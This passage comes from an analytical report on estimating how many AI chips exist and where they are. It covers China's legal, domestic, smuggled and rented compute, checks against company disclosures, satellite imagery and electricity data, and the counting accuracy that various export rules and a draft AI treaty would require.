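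*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Estimates of China's stock therefore depend heavily on whether they include Hong Kong. These chips belong on a separate line under the rule that a chip is counted when it is delivered to a buyer.

### Chinese-made chips

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The table uses figures collected by Epoch AI. The last column gives them in H100e, using Epoch's weights of about 0.35 for an Ascend 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

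| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bloomberg | not covered | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |

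The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had obtained many of its logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and imported high-bandwidth memory before the United States tightened export controls. Chips built from those parts belong in an estimate of China's stock because they are in China and work. The department's lower figure might be the better starting point for forecasting what China could make if cut off from foreign parts.

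Bernstein and SemiAnalysis disagree mainly about the mix of chip models. SemiAnalysis estimates only 15% more chips than Bernstein but about 40% more capacity, because most of the chips in its estimate are the newer model.

Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is now 800,000 chips, but earlier expectations were much lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000 for that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Its conclusion doesn't depend on the lower figure, because it calculates that even with 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, Huawei would produce only about 5% and then 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

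Smaller Chinese designers matter more when counting chips than when adding up computing capacity. Zakaria credits nine of them with about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but with only 204,000 H100e of capacity, compared with Huawei's 701,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest of the nine, with 470,000 chips.

Cambricon is the best documented of the nine because its annual report gives unit numbers. It made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices, which leaves 110,000 of the main AI model, up from 25,000 in 2024. The total for the two years is 135,000, whereas Zakaria's figure is 170,000, or 26% higher. Since estimates differ this much for a company that publishes its unit sales, those for private companies are probably worse.

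Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models, and that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to 600,000 that year. These are targets, and some of the chips will be late or faulty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. If Nvidia supplies two-thirds of the 31 million H100e projected earlier, Huawei would produce at most about 800,000 H100e.

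Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's output of computing power.

All these totals use rated speeds. By that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but Epoch AI warns that the ratings may not reflect real performance. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 with known hardware were trained on Chinese chips, which gives some reason to doubt the ratings.

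### Smuggled chips

CNAS, a Washington think tank, also made one of the main estimates of smuggling. Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated from cases that six news outlets had reported independently.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock imply about 100,000 H100s. This is weak evidence, because sellers can exaggerate and two of them can advertise the same chips.

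Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. It first collected allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which come to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. It then calculated

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of all smuggling that has come to light.

Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e. At its central detection rate of 25%, that implies about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e reached China. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 10% would raise the estimate to 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to about 165,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and Epoch AI's guess draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

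Two cases account for 89% of the alleged capacity. One involves Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. The other is a US prosecution of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of those servers reached China, though other parts of the indictment suggest a larger share. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received most or all of the servers, which would need over 100 megawatts, while Thailand's total data-centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts. This makes it unlikely that the servers stayed in Thailand, but it doesn't establish where they went.

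Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of resellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38–150 sellers, each selling 204–12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some smuggled chips bypass these sellers, so the estimate is then scaled up. If 82% pass through them, the total is about 146,000. The full model also allows for a few very large sellers, which raises the total.

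Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, and the blend of the two methods gives 660,000. Epoch AI puts more weight on the method with the lower median, so an ordinary weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. Epoch AI explains that the blend is higher because it averages random draws from two lopsided distributions, which raises the median and narrows the interval. The interval is probably too narrow, since both methods use some of the same cases.

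| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's work. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges.

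It is easy to confuse chips with H100e here, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, or it could be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e, mislabeled as chips. ChinaTalk's estimate corresponds to only 378,000 chips.

### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

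In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, got this number from its own model of where every AI chip goes. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

Converting gigawatts into chips requires knowing what the power figure covers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million" GPUs for 1.5 gigawatts, or 1,000 watts each, which is what a Blackwell chip draws by itself. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of the server and the network, the CoreWeave figures from the previous section imply far fewer chips.

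| What 1.5 gigawatts covers | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, all B200s | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Computing equipment, all B200s | 720,000 | 1.8 million |
| Computing equipment, all H100s | 1.03 million | 1.03 million |

The lower two rows are more plausible, because data centres' power figures normally cover whole systems. Both rows are compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e, which only runs to the end of 2025.

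Trade statistics are a partial check on the extra year. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. At $36,000–49,000 per Blackwell GPU, that would buy 560,000–760,000 H100e. Adding these to Epoch AI's median gives 1.2–1.4 million H100e, between the lower two rows.

Their best evidence is the price per machine. Servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000–450,000 in 2026. An eight-GPU H100 server costs about $309,000 and an ordinary server far less, so many of these machines probably contained AI chips. The mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records is weaker evidence. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China, but, as with the Malaysian gap, legal trade through a third country can produce such a mismatch because China records where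 goods were made.

Outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure, because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers and gives no uncertainty range. The firm believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but its public evidence barely covers them.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest part of Zakaria's total and the part he trusts least. He assigned a range to each known data centre serving Chinese customers, the biggest of which is a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered data centres. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell him what share of their computing serves Chinese firms.

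*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is the capacity left after American AI labs have rented theirs, so it is the most that Chinese companies could rent. The low end is closer to what reporters have found and, according to the post, more likely.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems to overstate the problem, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, and the engineers giving instructions can be anywhere.

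China's total may soon fall. A US agency began mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule restricting them followed in November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If they succeed, China's total will shrink even though the chips will stay in place and keep running for someone else.

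### Working backwards from AI use

A supply-side count adds up chips, while a demand-side count estimates how much work the chips do and infers how many that work would take. Nick Corvino used the demand-side method in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* without knowing Zakaria's result, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that answering users' requests, recommending videos, running surveillance systems and similar work keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e for it. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e. The total is about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as a minimum.

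The last step is to multiply that minimum of 558,000 chips by five, because Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment. This gives a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses.

This step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of chips working at any moment, it should apply only to the busy chips, which are the 237,000 plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that total of 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

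The amount of work is just as uncertain. Chinese officials have said that the country's AI systems process 140 trillion tokens a day, and a reader commenting on ChinaTalk calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e. That implies the same rate as Corvino's, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. Since 7.3 million is far above any supply-side estimate, the rate is probably too low for much of this work. Small models need much less computing per token, and the official total may include other tokens that need little computing.

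The agreement between the two counts is therefore weak confirmation. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarised them as converging on 2.5–2.8 million, but the error range is wider, running from below 2 million to about 5 million even by the two counts' own figures.

### China's official totals

China's government publishes totals for "intelligent computing", its term for AI capacity, separately from general-purpose computing and supercomputing. These totals add up the operations per second of computing centres in China, so they leave out chips rented abroad. They can include older or smaller chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, and smuggled ones if a centre's operator reports their capacity.

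A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, as a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An estimator must know the number format to convert the total.

| If the official total is in | H100s needed to match it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | about 24 million |
| 16-bit operations | 1.6 million |
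| 8-bit operations | 0.8 million |

The estimate in the first row is impossible because it exceeds the world total. The second estimate fits best with other evidence. Legal imports, Chinese-made chips and Epoch AI's median for smuggling add up to about 2.0 million H100e, and chips that were not yet running could account for the difference between that total and the second estimate.

China's industry ministry aims to reach 9,800 exaflops (9.8 million petaflops) by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If both figures use the same definition, China plans to expand its capacity about sixfold in five years, or 44% a year. By comparison, the world's stock tripled in 2025.

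### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power cluster around 5%, 10% and 15%. They differ mostly because they include different chips. The next table starts with the legal and domestic chips that Epoch AI tracks and adds one group at a time, using the world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips included | China's total (million H100e) | Share of the world |
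|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, Huawei and Cambricon | 1.2 | 6% |
| Plus smaller Chinese designers | 1.4 | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 2.0 | 10% |
| Plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's median) | 3.0 | 15% |

The published 5% roughly matches the first row. It comes from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, which lists just over a million H100e for Chinese companies and excludes smuggled chips.

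The other two matches are partly luck. The published 10% comes from customs records and data on domestic production since 2022. It includes smuggled chips only if Chinese customs recorded their arrival, and nobody knows how many were recorded. The published 15% is a share of 16-bit computing speed and comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an incomplete list of clusters from early 2025. It excludes chips rented abroad, while ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million, or 14% of the world total, includes them.

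The 10% figure is the most suitable for estimating what China could keep using if other countries cut it off. An estimate of what Chinese companies can train or run today should also include rented chips, which brings the share closer to 15%. The 5% figure is useful for checking what legal trade and domestic factories have supplied, but it is almost certainly too low as an estimate of China's capability.

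Any of these shares should also come with a date, because the world total is growing. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, but only about 1.2% of the 50 million H100e expected by the end of 2026.

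## Checking estimates against disclosures, data centres and electricity

Amazon's February 2026 announcement provided the closest thing yet to a blind test of a published AI chip count. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was 79% too high.

### Why the Trainium2 count was wrong

Epoch AI had based part of its estimate on two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, where Amazon runs Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the Indiana campus held 714,000 of the chips at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi campus 320,000. The rest of the estimate was a guess about chips elsewhere.

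After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI turned this reasoning into a model. It assumes that the campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s, which puts the campuses' share of the total between 42% and 77%. By Amazon's figure, the share was 74%. Epoch AI therefore most likely erred by assuming too many chips outside the two campuses, though it may also have overcounted the chips inside them.

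The original estimate gave only one bound, a likely minimum of two million, and it was wrong. The written-out model gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million. That interval contains Amazon's figure, but this doesn't count as a success because Epoch AI already knew that figure.

An older forecast was more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that 1.1 million Trainium2s would be made that year. If 80% of all Trainium2s were made in 2025, as a SemiAnalysis chart suggests, the forecast implies a total of 1.4 million. Some of that accuracy must be luck, since the forecast was for the year ahead.

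Because Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number for its Trainium2 count, that count no longer tests the method. Amazon has published no figure for Trainium3, so estimators may soon have to rely on the same kind of site evidence again.

### Nvidia's seven million chips

The estimates matched Nvidia's figures more closely, but the comparison wasn't blind, because Huang gave his sales figures in late 2025, before Epoch AI published its model. Both sets of figures cover sales outside China through October 2025.

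| | Model | Nvidia's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +7.5% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, number of chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The total number of chips is almost right because the two errors nearly cancel. They cancel less when the total is measured in H100e, because each missing Blackwell counts as two and a half Hoppers.

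Rounding could explain the Hopper error but not the Blackwell one, where Huang's figure was six million pieces of silicon and the model implies about five million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices slightly too high, or missed sales of cheaper Blackwell variants.

We estimate that the revenue split explains roughly half of the gap. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.8 billion at the model's average price, which would buy about 220,000 Blackwells. Blackwell prices about 8% lower than assumed would close the rest of the gap.

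Two larger errors also partly cancel out in the Hopper count. The model attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, whereas Huang said $100 billion, and it implies an average price of about $29,000, against Huang's $25,000. Dividing revenue that is 26% too high by a price that is 17% too high gives a count that is only 7.5% too high. If Epoch AI had corrected only the price, its estimate would have risen to five million Hoppers and become less accurate.

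Epoch AI's intervals cover individual chips and periods, so they can't be compared directly with these totals. In the third quarter of 2024, the low end of the interval for the H100 and H200 was 15% below the median. If this held in every quarter, the Hopper range would start at 3.7 million and include Nvidia's figure. For Blackwell, using the lowest assumed prices raises the count only to about 2.9 million, so Nvidia's figure of three million is slightly above the range that price uncertainty alone would allow.

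Epoch AI later adjusted its Hopper prices to stay close to Huang's number, as described earlier, but left the Blackwell difference unresolved.

### Other revisions in 2026

Google has not published a TPU total, so nobody knows whether raising the estimate of TPU capacity by 36% in January 2026 made it more accurate.

| Estimate | Compared with | Wrong or revised by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips | Amazon's disclosure | 1.79 |
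| TPU capacity | Revised estimate | 1.36 |
| Blackwell chips | Nvidia's disclosure | 1.18 |
| Hopper chips | Nvidia's disclosure | 1.08 |

Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Only the Trainium2 estimate was off by more than that, and Epoch AI has described Trainium as the estimate it trusts least. Even well-calibrated 90% intervals should miss one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that Epoch AI's intervals are generally too narrow.

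Cambricon's annual report matches analysts' estimates of its AI chip shipments, but partly because of an assumption. Analysts had estimated that the company shipped 25,000–26,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, and the report implies that it produced 25,042 chips that year. That figure covers all of Cambricon's products. Epoch AI assigned all 25,042 to the main AI chip partly because the analysts' estimates were so close.

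Some revisions change what a figure includes. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data. Anyone who compares China's total before and after that date could mistake the change for new purchases.

### From satellite images to chips

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it produces so much heat. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, since warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

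Local permits provide other evidence. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit may list the number of generators and their capacity. These generators can often meet a site's full power demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup capacity.

To estimate power from an image, Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

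IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

and

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74).

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The factor of 1.74 allows for processors, networking and other equipment besides the AI chips. Cooling and electrical losses raise the whole facility's power to about 1.2 times the IT power at a hyperscaler and 1.4 times elsewhere.

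At a Google data centre in Omaha, for example, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is 211.7 megawatts by standard conversions.

The model also failed badly at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. In other comparisons, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

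Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For its data-centre estimates in general, it uses an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way. A site estimated at 100,000 H100e would then have an 80% interval of 67,000–150,000 and a 90% interval of about 59,000–168,000.

Converting power into H100e, as with the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, also requires knowing the type of chip. If no one has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

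For Stargate Abilene, six sources give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its ratio for the site, about 864 H100e per megawatt, seems to be based on the whole facility's power. At that ratio, the campus's 510,000 H100e in March 2026 would need 590 megawatts, almost exactly the total for four buildings at 147 megawatts each. CoreWeave's megawatts seem to cover only computing equipment, so applying the ratio to them would undercount its chips.

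### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye applied this method to one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers. The other two zones had four apparently finished buildings, with a combined IT capacity of 286 megawatts.

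Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that those fans were turning. Three buildings seemed to be operating, and the fourth was due to start by the end of December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power in use at 170 megawatts. This is well below the capacity of the three buildings because Epoch AI assumes that rack occupancy is 76%, the reported average for the surrounding district. Assuming that every rack was full would raise the estimate by almost a third.

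Cottier and Bye infer from the buildings' opening dates that the site contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips provide 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000–141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The same 170 megawatts would run B200s totalling about 204,000 H100e at CoreWeave's 2,080 watts per chip, so applying an American ratio of capacity to power would overstate this site's capacity 2.5-fold.

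The 105,000 chips are about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, a share that Cottier and Bye consider plausible. This is a useful check, because a site that needed more chips than Huawei had sold would reveal a mistake. But it doesn't confirm the sales estimate, because Cottier and Bye used that estimate to decide which chips were in the buildings.

The conversion can vary even between two Chinese sites thought to run mostly on 910Cs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts, or 557 per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger. Applying one site's ratio to the other would give an estimate off by about 15%, even with the right chip model and a perfect power estimate.

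### What site tracking misses

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracked sites held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% interval 30–79%). The tracked sites can therefore show that an estimate of the world total is too low, but they are much less useful for showing that one is too high. If the true total were half the published one, their capacity would still fit within it.

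Much of the remainder may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which are small compared with the largest campuses and attract less attention from reporters. At Abilene's ratio, a 100-megawatt site still holds 86,000 H100e, more than Horinger does now. If about 40 million H100e are running worldwide, the untracked 54% would fill about 250 sites of that size.

Amazon's standard buildings are also difficult to assess. The cooling model doesn't work on them because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

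Buildings with mixed uses cause overcounting. If ordinary servers use a fifth of a site's power and the estimator assigns all the site's power to AI chips, the count will be 25% too high. Images also don't show which tenant uses which chips. For the VNET site, Epoch AI can say only that ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips.

Satellite images are still a useful check on company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined Khazna's site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies between what companies had announced and the activity visible in the images, and warned against relying only on permits and official timelines.

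### The electricity check

An estimate of the world's AI chips must be wrong if running them would take more power than data centres use. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the 15 million H100e then counted would require over 10 gigawatts. That figure probably covers the chips alone. Nvidia's four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells draw about 5.8 gigawatts by themselves, and would need about 12 gigawatts with their servers and cooling.

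Ten gigawatts for 15 million H100e is 0.67 kilowatts each. Total power is about 2.1 times the chip power, after multiplying by 1.74 for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for the building.

Annual electricity use depends on the average number of chips running during the year. If the total sold tripled during 2025 to reach 20 million H100e, and chips took three months to start running, the number in operation rose from about 5 million to 15 million and averaged 9.2 million.

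| Step | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Average running stock | 9.2 million H100e |
| Chip power | 6.2 GW |
| Facility power | 12.9 GW |
| Electricity at full power all year | 113 TWh |
| Electricity at 60% of full power | 68 TWh |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures for electricity demand. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh). AI chips and their facilities would therefore have used 14–23% of the total, which is plausible.

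The IEA doesn't give a total for AI-focused data centres there, but its growth rates imply a ceiling. In 2025, demand from all data centres grew by 17%, or about 70 TWh, while demand from AI-focused sites grew by 50%, so a third of the AI-focused sites' consumption that year was new. If other data centres didn't cut their use, that third was at most about 70 TWh, and AI-focused sites' total consumption was at most about 210 TWh.

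The chip count passes this test, but some very inaccurate counts would too. If the chips ran at full power, the stock could be almost twice as large before it reached the ceiling, and at 60% of full power it could be three times as large.

The growth rates fit less well. Suppose every H100e sold before 2025 drew 700 watts and every one sold in 2025 drew 400, as on an efficient Blackwell chip. The power draw of all chips sold would still have more than doubled during 2025, from 4.7 to 10 gigawatts. A 50% increase in electricity use seems too small, even allowing for installation delays.

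The IEA's satellite tracking is closer to the chip data. It found that the capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year. Consumption may have grown more slowly because owners fill new buildings with servers gradually. The IEA's broader category of AI-focused sites may also include older ones that hardly grew.

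### When methods share inputs

Chip sales, site tracking and electricity figures overlap as evidence. Epoch AI often uses its ownership data to decide which chips are in a building, and it uses its data-centre tracking to estimate how many chips xAI owns. To avoid circular reasoning, its staff try to base site estimates only on ownership data that doesn't itself come from site tracking.

The official demand figures also depend partly on hardware counts. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes industry projections of server shipments as the key input to its model. If those projections are too high, the IEA's demand figures will be too, and could appear to confirm an inflated chip count.

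Agreement between estimates that share an input can be misleading. Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of 15%, made up of 12% from the shared input and 9% from separate sources (√(12² + 9²) = 15). The shared error affects both equally, so they typically differ by only about 13%, compared with 21% if their errors were fully independent. This makes them look more accurate, but averaging them reduces the error only to 13.6%, compared with 10.6% for independent errors.

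The Trainium2 estimate, an extreme case, was based on Amazon's campuses, so checking it against them would have shown perfect agreement even though the total was 79% too high. Amazon's own count revealed the error because it didn't depend on a guess about chips at other sites.

Metered electricity could provide similarly independent evidence. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would replace estimates of their power use with data from each facility. An estimator would still have to separate the power used by AI chips from that used by ordinary servers, but could start from a measured total that doesn't rely on chip sales data.

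## How accurate a count each kind of rule needs

A count with a 20% error is accurate enough to follow the growth of the world's AI chip stock, but checking that nobody has hidden 100,000 H100e requires an error about 80 times smaller. The table ranks six uses of a chip count from least to most demanding.

| Use | Rule or proposal | Number it turns on | What someone must know | Tolerable error (90% interval) |
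|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following trends | Draft treaty, first stage | Growth, about 2.5-fold a year | World total | ±20%, if it stays the same each year |
| Comparing countries | Draft treaty, seats on its council | Shares of about 72% and 10% | Total for each country | A factor of 2 |
| Judging export controls | US rule on the H200, January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 per chip | China's total, by source | A factor of 1.7 |
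| Enforcing national quotas | US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 790 million TPP per country | Each country's total, by type of buyer | ±10% |
| Finding large clusters | US remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Size, place and user of each cluster | No total is enough |
| Verifying a limit or halt | Draft treaty, in force | 16 H100e per cluster, 10^24 operations per training run | Every cluster and what it runs | ±0.25% to detect 100,000 hidden H100e |

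Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show that it is safe. No government has adopted the draft, but its limits are unusually specific, so we can calculate what enforcing them would take.

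### Trends, countries and export controls

In the first stage of the draft, the United States and China would track chips and make limited declarations. A percentage error that stays the same every year doesn't affect the measured growth rate. If every total is 20% too high, the stock still appears to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Errors that change from year to year distort estimates of growth. If two totals a year apart each have an independent error of ±13%, measured growth of 2.5-fold could be anywhere from 2.1-fold to 3.0-fold. If the totals are four years apart, the same errors leave a range of only 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Estimators who want a reliable trend should therefore keep the same method, or recalculate the old totals when they change it.

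A rough count is also fairly safe for comparing the largest countries. The draft gives the first two seats on its governing council to the United States and China because they lead in AI, and chips are one measure of that lead. The customs estimates put their shares of the capacity added since 2022 at about 72% and 10%. Even if the American figure were 20% too high and the Chinese figure were half the true one, the United States would still have three times as much as China. Smaller countries, many of which hold around 1% of the world total or less, are harder to rank.

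Export controls often don't require a count of chips. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the US controls, began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An exporter can check both figures on a data sheet. The H200 is under the TPP limit, and the GB200 is well over it.

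Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a vendor's blog post, also mentions a 50% cap on volume. If the cap compares a chipmaker's sales in China with its sales elsewhere, its own sales records would be enough to check compliance.

Judging whether the controls work does require an estimate. Chinese companies had about 1.4 million H100e from legal imports and domestic factories at the end of 2025. Suppose a government wants to know whether smuggled chips make up a quarter or half of the stock inside China. A quarter would mean about 470,000 smuggled H100e, and half would mean 1.4 million. The second figure is about three times the first, so an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.7 could distinguish them. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million, includes both.

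### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and fuel plants. Under its standard agreement, the agency aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how an advisory group put numbers on these terms in 1977.

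A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. Studies of inspection plans usually use targets of a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing.

The basic calculation is a material balance:

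material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and has 104 left. Six kilograms are unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because each of the four measurements has some error. If the standard error of the balance (the typical size of its error) is 4 kilograms, a plant that lost nothing would still appear to be missing 6 kilograms or more about one year in fifteen.

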